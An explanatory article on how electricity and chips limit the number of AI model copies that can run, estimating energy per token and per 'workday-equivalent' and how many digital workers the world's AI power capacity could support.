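# Electricity as a limit on how much AI labor can be deployed, and on the pace of economic change

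## What it takes to run AI models, and why electricity matters

How much work artificial intelligence (AI) can do at any one time depends on how many computer chips are available to run it and how much electricity feeds them. Even if a company builds an AI system that handles customer complaints as well as a person, replacing the world's call-center staff would require running enough copies of it to handle all the calls. Every copy takes up hardware in a data center, a building full of servers that draws power day and night. Public debate about AI and electricity is mostly about household bills and the climate. A less familiar question is whether a power shortage could hold back AI's effect on the economy even while the best models kept improving.

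### Training, inference and tokens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the fastest-growing source of AI's energy demand. A developer trains one by running an enormous amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a leading model takes around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that would take about 400 million years. To finish in a reasonable time, developers run hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in parallel, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). Experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released take several times as much computation as the final training run.

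Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. When a user sends a request, chips use the model's weights to produce an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter than a word. An ordinary chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, about a trillionth of the number used in training.

A developer therefore pays for training once and for inference again with every piece of work. The finished model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas every new doctor needs their own medical education. To do any work, a copy must be loaded into the memory of working chips, which then do new calculations for each token. Providers save a good deal by having one loaded copy serve many requests together, but the calculations for each request are still necessary, so doubling the amount of work of the same kind roughly doubles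 the chip time and electricity needed.

AI requests vary enormously in how much electricity they use. Google put its median text request at 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in ten seconds, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). A request to an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a longer job in many steps, can take around 50 watt-hours for the GPUs alone if it also involves extended reasoning, which is about two hundred times as much. Paid work such as writing and testing a program is more like the agent's job than the chatbot's, so the low figures for chatbots are a poor guide to how much electricity an AI workforce would need.

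### Power, energy and computing capacity

Newspapers often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and for data centers it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, and it is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

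Gigawatts indicate how much equipment can run at once, and terawatt-hours indicate how much electricity it uses over a year. Converting one into the other requires knowing how heavily the equipment is used. The market research firm Gartner expects all the world's data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026, against a power demand of 132 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). Running 132 GW all year would take about 1,160 TWh, so Gartner's figures correspond to an average draw of a little under half the peak.

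The chips use less than half of an AI data center's power. Nvidia's H100 GPU, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a rated power of 700 watts. The site also has to power other processors, memory, networking gear, power converters and cooling. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the whole site's power needs by multiplying the chip's rated power by 2.5. On that basis, one H100 at full load accounts for about 1,750 watts, nearly 50% more than the average American household draws. The multiplier is rough and comes from one recent Nvidia server design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total at "roughly twice" the chip's rated power, which would lower the H100's figure to 1,400 watts.

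Rankings of individual data centers usually give IT power, which is the power the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. To estimate the whole site's power from IT power, Epoch multiplies by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. The 2.5 multiplier is larger because it applies to the power of the chip alone.

Counting chips is no better than counting watts as a measure of what AI can do, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. AI companies now widely use 8-bit arithmetic, which is a low-precision kind. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

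H100-equivalents are based on a chip's listed computing speed, but the speed of real inference also depends on the chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore good for comparing stocks of hardware, but they can badly understate how fast the capacity to do work is rising.

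### How much electricity AI uses now

AI power capacity is the electrical power that the world's AI data centers can draw, including power for cooling and other equipment. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that it was about 30 GW at the end of 2025. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW).

Epoch arrived at the number by adding up the rated power of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022 and applying the factor of 2.5. The result is roughly an upper bound, because it assumes that every chip sold was running at full power simultaneously, and some had not yet been fully installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. If power scales with computing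 capacity, the running chips would need 18 to 24 GW, or slightly more, since the older chips that were already installed use more power for the same computation.

Energy statistics provide a check on this estimate. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles the most widely used energy data, estimated in April 2026 that data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. Data centers devoted to AI used 155 TWh of this, and their use rose by half during the year. Over a full year, 155 TWh is an average draw of nearly 18 GW. The total computing power of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, so the average draw for the year should be well below the capacity at its end, and the two estimates are roughly consistent.

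Data centers used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones about 0.5 percent. In the United States the figures were about 5 percent and probably 2 percent. The shares are much higher in some places. Our World in Data reports that data centers take more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland. This concentration matters because a new site has to connect to a particular grid, however much power is available elsewhere.

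Other estimates differ, sometimes by a lot. S&P Global's figure for data center electricity use in 2025 is 788 TWh, which is higher than the IEA's partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Gartner's is lower, at 447 TWh. Before comparing two reports, it helps to check what each one covers.

There is less evidence for 2026. Ostrovsky wrote in July only that AI draws "tens of gigawatts". Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh this year, up from 95 TWh in 2025. That excludes cooling. Multiplying it by Epoch's site overhead of 1.2 to 1.4 gives an average draw of 24 to 28 GW, and capacity must be higher than the average. Chip sales also suggest that electricity use is growing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Electricity use grows more slowly because each generation of chips does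 more computing per watt.

AI data centers are growing too. The largest one that Epoch tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. In the same month, the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Most of that capacity is still to come, but if their owners finish them, these 93 sites alone would need far more power than all the AI chips in the world did at the end of 2025.

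In its central projection, the IEA expects data centers to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity, with AI-focused sites tripling their use. Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh and warns that grids will not be able to supply that much.

### Two claims about electricity

People who say that electricity will hold AI back may mean that it will slow advances in the capability frontier, which is what the most capable existing models can do, however few copies are running. Training these models and the research behind it need very large data centers. They may instead mean that electricity will slow the spread of models into paid work by limiting how many copies can run, because each additional digital worker needs its own share of chips and power. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human worker, on tasks that AI can do. The number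 of digital workers a gigawatt supports depends on how many tokens the work takes and how efficiently the chips produce them.

AI models can keep improving even when electricity limits their deployment, mainly because a developer trains a model once but needs power every time the model runs. Suppose that AI power capacity stopped growing tomorrow. A leading developer could still use one large site for several months to train a better model than any that exists. But it could not use that model to do the world's office work, because this would take a large part of all the capacity there is.

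Even if the world's total computing power for AI grows slowly, the leading developers can expand faster for a while by taking a bigger share of it. The economy as a whole cannot do this. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If current trends hold, the developers' advantage will not last long. Starting from a combined share of 20 percent and growing a third faster than the world total, they would be using about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, a shortage of power would limit training much more directly.

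It is hard to say how much electricity goes to training today. Our World in Data thinks it likely that inference uses more electricity than training, and notes that training xAI's Grok 4, a fairly large model, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 percent of all the electricity that AI used in 2025. This comparison understates training's share because it counts one final run and leaves out the experiments, which took up more than three quarters of the computation spent on research and development at the developers Epoch examined.

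Experts disagree about whether electricity is the scarce input. Linglan Wang, an analyst at Gartner, says power availability now constrains AI capacity. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably supply enough, because electricity costs little compared with chips and companies that can afford the chips will find a way to pay for the power. The IEA sees bottlenecks nearly everywhere, including a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Where chips are the tighter limit, building more power plants would not increase the number of digital workers.

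The number of digital workers matters most to people who expect explosive growth, which economists define as world output growing by roughly 30 percent a year or more. At that rate output would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate of about 3 percent. Proponents note that a country can add machines much faster than it can add people, and that extra machines add less and less output when there is nobody to work with them. If AI can do the work, money spent on chips and power supply adds workers as well as machines. The new workers produce more, part of what they produce pays for more chips, and some of them do research that makes the next round cheaper. This process depends on running many copies of a model, and even a brilliant model would set off very little of it with only a hundred copies.

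Each round of the loop depends on data centers and the grid, so a limit on power would constrain it there. Growth in computing power also depends on economic growth. Epoch calculates that once the top developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing power, keeping their own growing fourfold a year would require the industry's investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

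## How many AI workers a gigawatt can run

Four quantities determine how many digital workers the world's AI power capacity can support:

digital workers = power for AI × share used for inference × tokens per unit of energy ÷ tokens per workday-equivalent

A workday-equivalent is the AI output that matches what a person produces in eight hours. The inference share excludes electricity used for training and experiments. Tokens per unit of energy converts the rest of a day's electricity into tokens, and the last term converts the tokens into workday-equivalents. The result is the number of workday-equivalents AI can produce each day, which equals the number of digital workers if each produces one per day.

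The last two terms combine into one number, the energy per workday-equivalent. A gigawatt running inference around the clock supplies 24 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. That supports 1.2 million digital workers if a workday-equivalent takes 20 kWh, or 12 million if it takes 2 kWh. Most of the disagreement about the size of the AI workforce comes from different estimates of the energy per workday-equivalent.

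### How well analysts know each term

The power term is the least uncertain part of the calculation. Estimates for the end of 2025 range from about 18 GW to 30 GW, so the error is probably less than a factor of two. Estimates for single companies are less certain. In October 2025 Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. After OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, Epoch AI calculated about 1.7 million from that capacity.

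Companies rarely publish the share of their chips used for inference (running finished models). Epoch estimated from press reports that the share was 44 percent for OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI may not be typical, and the industry-wide share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Providers also keep spare chips for busy hours, so some inference chips are idle at any given moment.

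Engineers can measure tokens per unit of energy by running a model on a server and reading the power meter. But the result varies more than a hundredfold with the size of the model, the length of the input and the number of requests the server handles at once.

Tokens per workday-equivalent is the hardest term to estimate, since researchers can only infer it from tasks that both people and AI have done. It also depends on which tokens are counted. An AI agent sends its accumulated history back to the model at every step, so it reads far more tokens than it writes. *Compute as People*, a short essay on this conversion, cites eight-hour agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the nonprofit METR. Each run used about 29 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. A calculation that uses total tokens for one term and output tokens for the other could therefore be wrong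 by a factor of about 60.

### Epoch's estimate of seven million workers

Epoch's October 2025 calculation estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5, its leading model at the time. It left out electricity and started with 44 percent of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 480,000. Epoch assumed that chips reach only 5 to 30 percent of their listed speed during inference, which leaves around 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so OpenAI's chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

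The number of tokens processed per day can also be estimated from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for companies that connect their own software to the model, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day at the time, so the estimate is at least plausible.

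People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that one GPT-5 token is equal to one token of human thought, which Epoch doubted.

Epoch also used METR's tests, which measure how long software tasks take people and whether AI models can do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the METR figures with the thinking-speed figure produced a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

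Earlier writers divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, which Epoch takes to be about 10^15 calculations per second. OpenAI's 10^25 calculations a day would then support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch's article describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap comes from working hours, because the brain method is based on 24 hours of brain activity a day and the token method on an eight-hour workday. Using eight hours for both raises the brain-based count to about 350,000 and cuts the gap to 20-fold. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

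Two other estimates are also in the millions. *Compute as People* used METR's data to equate half an hour on an H100 with an hour of expert work, so the 4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2024 could supply about 8 million workers at once. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated a worldwide total of 6.8 million based on the number of GPUs and 15.4 million based on power, assuming 10 GW for inference and 650 watts per worker.

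The totals are similar partly by coincidence, since Epoch counted one company's inference chips and the other two counted the world's. Epoch's estimate works out to about 15 workday-equivalents per chip per day, while that of *Compute as People* works out to 6, counting each of its round-the-clock workers as three shifts.

### Working back from prices

An energy engineer published a model in 2026 for estimating AI's electricity use from what customers pay. A workday-equivalent takes about 12 million tokens, input and output together, which costs the customer about $17 at $1.40 per million tokens. About 60 percent of that, or $10, goes to delivering the service. Electricity makes up about 12 percent of the delivery cost, or $1.20, which buys 20 kWh at $0.06 per kWh. A billion digital workers on a 250-day working year would therefore use 5,000 TWh, about 16 percent of the world's current electricity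 consumption.

The engineer's first version assumed 140 million tokens per workday-equivalent at $5 per million. With everything else unchanged, that would have meant 840 kWh per workday-equivalent, 42 times the revised figure. The engineer changed these assumptions because of evidence from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that had published what AI agents cost on its own analysts' work. Eight hours of that work took roughly 7 to 30 million tokens, at about $1 per million. This is the best evidence on tokens per workday-equivalent from paid work rather than a benchmark, but it comes from one firm, and making charts and spreadsheets may be among the easier jobs to hand over to AI.

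The engineer then asked whether AI could do half of the world's labor by 2030. If the world added 1,000 TWh of annual generation each year for four years and all of it went to AI, AI would have 4,000 TWh a year. At 15 million tokens per workday-equivalent, the model's estimate is 11,000 TWh, nearly three times that amount, though the engineer calls it close to the target. By simple proportion, average use would have to stay below about 5.5 million tokens, not the engineer's figure of around 10 million.

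Prices are an indirect guide to energy use because they include profit, and providers may sell some services below cost. The 12 percent electricity share is also probably too high for the newest hardware. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the cost of owning one Nvidia Blackwell chip at $1.86 an hour and the chip's power draw at 1.87 kW. At $0.06 per kWh, electricity would be about 6 percent of that cost.

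### Measuring energy per token

The 20 kWh figure can be checked by starting from hardware performance. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, and by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of the GB200 version and 21,000 of the newer GB300. A theoretical calculation gave 640,000 output tokens per second for a GB200 rack, but adjusting it to fit 111 real test runs lowered this to 400,000. In the best fit, chips reached about 65 percent of their listed computing speed and 30 percent of their listed memory speed, with a short delay at every step.

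At 1.87 kW per chip, including a share of the cooling, a GB200 rack draws about 135 kW. Doubleword's *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, a post by a company that sells inference services, puts a GB300 rack at 143 kW. All the racks together would draw about 6.6 GW. Dividing that by Epoch's throughput gives the energy per token:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all racks | Joules per output token | Joules per token, input included |
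|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 13 | 0.10 |

(A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.) The bottom row is typical of a long coding session, and its energy per output token is 40 times that of the top row. With a long input, the chips process 129 tokens for every one they write, compared with 9 for a short input, which accounts for a factor of 14. The remaining factor of nearly 3 arises because each token processed also takes more energy when the input is long.

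In the prefill stage, the chips process a request's whole input and store intermediate results for every token in a cache. The model relates each token to all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. In the decode stage, the chips write the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they must fetch both the model's weights and the cache from memory. Hundreds of simultaneous requests can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache, which grows with the input. With 8,000 input tokens, extra requests keep raising a GB200 rack's total output until it is serving about 870 at once, but with 25,000 the gains stop at about 130.

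Agents now send a large part of the traffic. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Most of what agents read is text that the model has already processed, so providers keep the cache between steps and skip the repeated prefill. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test built from real coding sessions, more than 95 percent of the input comes from the cache. Epoch treated every request as new, so the real penalty for long contexts is probably well below fortyfold. Some penalty remains because the chips must still read the whole cache to write each token.

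An AI agent can use far more energy per token when it has a server to itself. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server with two Blackwell GPUs running a 27-billion-weight model. One coding agent working alone used 58 joules per output token, 63 times the 0.92 joules the server used when answering as many chat requests as it could handle. No other requests shared the chips, the agent's context kept growing, and the GPUs sat nearly idle whenever it ran a command or a test. GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150 during those pauses, but the processors and fans kept drawing power. The GPUs accounted for only 55 to 59 percent of the total energy, so metering only the GPUs misses more than two fifths of it.

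A commercial provider can recover much of that loss by filling the pauses with other customers' requests, but this helps less when inputs are long. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with very short answers, handling 16 requests together cut energy per token 6.3-fold for 512-token inputs but only 1.2-fold for 4,000-token inputs. The model tested was tiny and even the longest inputs were short for an agent, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model.

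Vellaisamy and colleagues also found that energy per token can fall while the energy for the whole job rises. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the total rose fivefold. A provider can thus improve its tokens per kWh by having models write longer answers, without getting more work done.

### Reconciling the estimates

At 0.04 to 0.10 joules per token, counting input tokens, the 12 million tokens in the price-based model would use 0.14 to 0.34 kWh, and the 29.5 million tokens in a RE-Bench run would use 0.35 to 0.85 kWh. The price-based estimate of 20 kWh is at least 20 times, and perhaps 140 times, higher than these figures.

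Part of the gap arises because Epoch's throughput figure assumes every rack is busy every second, and no provider comes close to that. Frontier models also need more computation than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 (available from April 2026) as Moonshot charges for Kimi. Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin, which leaves a cost difference of nearly four times. Halving the electricity share, as the cost of owning a Blackwell chip suggests, would lower the price-based figure to 10 kWh. Together these adjustments could close most of the gap, though nobody outside the companies knows how busy their chips are.

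The chip-based estimates fall in between. OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would use 16 to 20 million kWh a day at 1.4 to 1.75 kW each, so Epoch's 7 million workers would use 2 to 3 kWh apiece. *Compute as People* comes to 6 or 7 kWh, and 650 watts for eight hours is 5.2 kWh. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a single agent used about 3 million joules, or 0.83 kWh, per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. If each task were worth an hour of a programmer's time, a workday would take 6.6 kWh. That figure is for a small model with no sharing. A few kilowatt-hours per workday-equivalent is therefore a reasonable central guess for current agents, and 20 kWh is a cautious one.

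### A worked example

If AI data centers draw 30 GW and use 40 percent of it for inference, inference uses 12 GW, or 288 million kWh a day. At 20 kWh per workday-equivalent, that would support about 14 million digital workers, or 1.4 percent of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. Because AI can run every day, including weekends, its output over a full year would match that of about 21 million people in full-time jobs.

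Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Change | Digital workers |
|---|---|
| No change | 14 million |
| 18 GW running instead of 30 GW | 9 million |
| 20 percent of power for inference | 7 million |
| 80 percent of power for inference | 29 million |
| 30 million tokens per workday-equivalent instead of 12 million | 6 million |
| 140 million tokens per workday-equivalent | 1.2 million |
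| 5 kWh per workday-equivalent instead of 20 | 58 million |
| 0.3 kWh per workday-equivalent | 960 million |

Errors in the power and inference terms change the estimate by about a factor of two, while errors in the token terms, or a different choice of model, change it by a factor of ten to a hundred. The 0.3 kWh row is for an efficient open-weight model on fully loaded chips. That is far from how companies run AI today, but it shows that the same power could support a much larger AI workforce if more efficient models were good enough for the work.

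Epoch's more recent estimate also depends heavily on the model used. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, worked from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They concluded that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run frontier-model agents for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure was about 8 billion. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the number of frontier agents running at once as 33 to 171 million. This number is lower because an agent running nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

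These totals are much higher than 14 million partly because they include two more years of chips and assume that every chip runs agents. Li and Bye also count hours, not work done, so an hour of an agent's time counts the same as an hour of an employee's. They note that delays in building data centers could hold back the hardware. A shortage of power would also limit how many agents can run, however many chips there are.

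### Objections to counting workers

Critics of the worker unit point out that no current model can do a whole job. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the researchers set for an employee. People who use the unit reply that it covers only tasks AI can already do, so 14 million digital workers does not mean 14 million jobs lost.

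That reply is fair, but it doesn't account for failed attempts. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a company has to throw away half of its agents' output, each accepted workday-equivalent takes twice as much energy, plus whatever it takes to find the mistakes. Most of the estimates use the energy per attempt, which would then be too low.

A second complaint is that tokens are a poor measure of work. SemiAnalysis reports that employees at one company competed for titles like "Token Legend" by leaving agents running for hours just to use up tokens. SemiAnalysis itself uses almost 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day. At 12 million tokens per workday-equivalent, every employee would have 20 digital workers. The firm may well get a lot out of its agents, but many of those tokens probably produce less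 work than the conversion implies.

It is best to measure energy per finished task. In another article, SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token, because a stronger model can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. For instance, Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus, but much of that difference disappears over a whole task. Luo and colleagues measure energy this way, at 3 million joules per software problem, but there are very few other such figures, especially for work other than programming.

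An average also leaves out large differences between kinds of work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that an agent produces 10 to 100 times as much code or written material as a person without AI, but is no faster than a person at using ordinary office software, where it needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A gigawatt could therefore support the equivalent of far more programmers than clerks. Separate counts for each kind of work would be more useful than one total, but nobody has the data for most kinds.

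Converting AI copies into an equivalent number of human-speed workers hides how fast each copy thinks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million workers at human speed. But a copy that thinks 50 times faster can finish a long chain of reasoning in a fiftieth of the time, whereas 50 copies at human speed can do so only if the reasoning splits into 50 parts that they can work on at once.

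Epoch argued in a July 2026 report that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work could slow research even with millions of virtual researchers. Customer complaints, by contrast, hardly depend on each other, so the number of digital workers is a good guide to how many complaints AI could handle.

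## How fast AI labor per gigawatt is growing

The number of digital workers rises when AI gets more power, when each kilowatt-hour produces more tokens, or when a workday-equivalent takes fewer tokens. Yearly growth factors multiply, so if power doubles and tokens per kilowatt-hour triple, the workforce grows sixfold. In logarithms, the growth rates add:

growth in digital workers = growth in power + growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency − growth in tokens per workday-equivalent

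Hardware efficiency is the number of calculations the chips do per joule, and software efficiency is the number of tokens of a given quality produced per calculation. The share of power that goes to inference can also grow, but not for long. If it is 40 percent now, it can rise at most 2.5-fold, to 100 percent.

### Power and newer chips

Nobody meters all the world's AI data centers, so the growth in their power use has to be estimated from chip data. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and its *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware energy efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. Dividing 2.6 by 1.4 gives power growth of about 1.9-fold. That agrees with Gartner's forecast that AI servers' electricity use will rise 84 percent in 2026, and with Ostrovsky's claim that data center power requirements are roughly doubling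 every year. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is lower, at 50 percent growth.

Growth in computing capacity has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grows about 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, so capacity growth is heading toward roughly 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth speeds up.

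Growth at the largest data centers is consistent with the 40 percent figure for hardware. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites improved by a little over 40 percent a year.

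How much of this gain reaches users depends on the kind of work. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 50 percent more 4-bit calculations per second than the GB200 for about 6 percent more power, which is again roughly 40 percent more calculations per watt. But the two racks read memory at the same speed. An agent with a long context spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so the newer rack is hardly more efficient for that work, although its larger memory can hold more requests at once.

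Agent work per gigawatt grows faster when measured across the whole stock of chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and dividing that by the growth in power gives a 2.4-fold increase in agent work per gigawatt. This pace may not last, because the figure covers a single year in which large, tightly connected racks were replacing older servers.

### Getting more from chips already installed

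Owners get better hardware only by buying it. Better software also works on the chips they have, with some exceptions.

Lower numerical precision is one such gain. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each and twice that at 8 bits. Halving their size lets chips write answers much faster, but the full benefit requires chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumed 4-bit calculations on Blackwell chips and 8-bit ones on H100s. H100s can still store weights in 4 bits, which saves memory but not arithmetic. Precision can't keep falling indefinitely, because the answers eventually get worse.

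Batching, or handling many requests together, saves more. According to a theoretical formula Epoch AI published in May 2026, going from 100 simultaneous requests to 870 raises a GB200 rack's output about sixfold. While the rack generates answers, it is mostly waiting for memory, so providers can also use its spare computing power to process the next batch of inputs. With 870 requests, this cuts the time for a full batch from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3.

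Speculative decoding also saves on memory reads. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. Every correct guess saves one pass. Epoch estimates that this makes writing three times as fast but doesn't speed up input processing, so total output rises 1.6- to 2-fold. It doesn't help when computing speed is the bottleneck.

Most of these gains come only once. Epoch thinks most major providers probably already use speculative decoding. Real test runs already reach 65 percent of the chips' listed computing speed and 30 percent of their listed memory speed. With the same model at the same precision, perfect software could therefore multiply output by about 1.5 where computing speed is the limit and by a little over 3 where memory speed is.

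Replacing the model can save far more energy. Developers keep learning to train smaller models that match the best large ones of a year earlier, and these run on both old and new chips. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices are a loose guide to energy, though, because much of a price cut can come out of profit. Kimi K2.6 scores about as high on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks as GPT-5 did in August 2025. Nine months later it cost $4 per million output tokens, against $10 for GPT-5, a 2.5-fold fall in price. If half of OpenAI's price was margin, as Epoch guesses, and Kimi K2.6 sells at cost, the cost of producing the tokens fell by only a fifth. This is a single pair of models from two companies.

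Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in the *Q4 earnings call* that the company cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 percent over 2025, which means about 4.5 times as much output per dollar. He credited better models, greater efficiency and higher utilization. Google didn't define the unit, and the figure probably includes gains from new chips. It is still the best evidence of what a large provider achieved in practice. But cheaper hardware would lower the unit cost without saving any electricity, so 4.5-fold is probably a generous estimate of the yearly gain in tokens per kilowatt-hour.

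### Tokens per task

Nobody has measured how fast tokens per workday-equivalent are changing. Epoch's October 2025 figures gave 0.8 to 8 million. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumed 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per workday, which is within Epoch's range, so the two estimates don't show a trend. The revised version of *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, the energy engineer's price-based model, gives a much lower figure, but that doesn't show a trend either, because the engineer was correcting an assumption.

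There is good evidence that tasks are getting longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) examined a sample of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026, 70 percent had asked for at least one piece of work that would take a person more than an hour, and 26 percent for one that would take more than eight hours. OpenAI calls these durations directional because a language model estimated them. At OpenAI, between November 2025 and June 2026, the median worker's output tokens rose 13-fold in the legal department, 27-fold in engineering and 56-fold in research.

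These increases are in tokens per person, and a person who hands over ten times as much work will use about ten times as many tokens. The workforce per gigawatt shrinks only if tokens grow faster than the work. This can happen when tasks get longer, because an agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads about 2.5 million tokens over a 50-step job and about 10 million over a 100-step job, or four times as many for twice the work. Caching and summarizing or dropping old material reduce this penalty but don't remove it.

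Better models have the opposite effect, since they make fewer mistakes and need fewer attempts at a given task. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether people use better agents for the same tasks or for harder ones.

### Supply and demand for tokens

In its May 2026 article, Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Computing capacity was growing at that rate, and memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch's proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, demand would about triple relative to supply every year.

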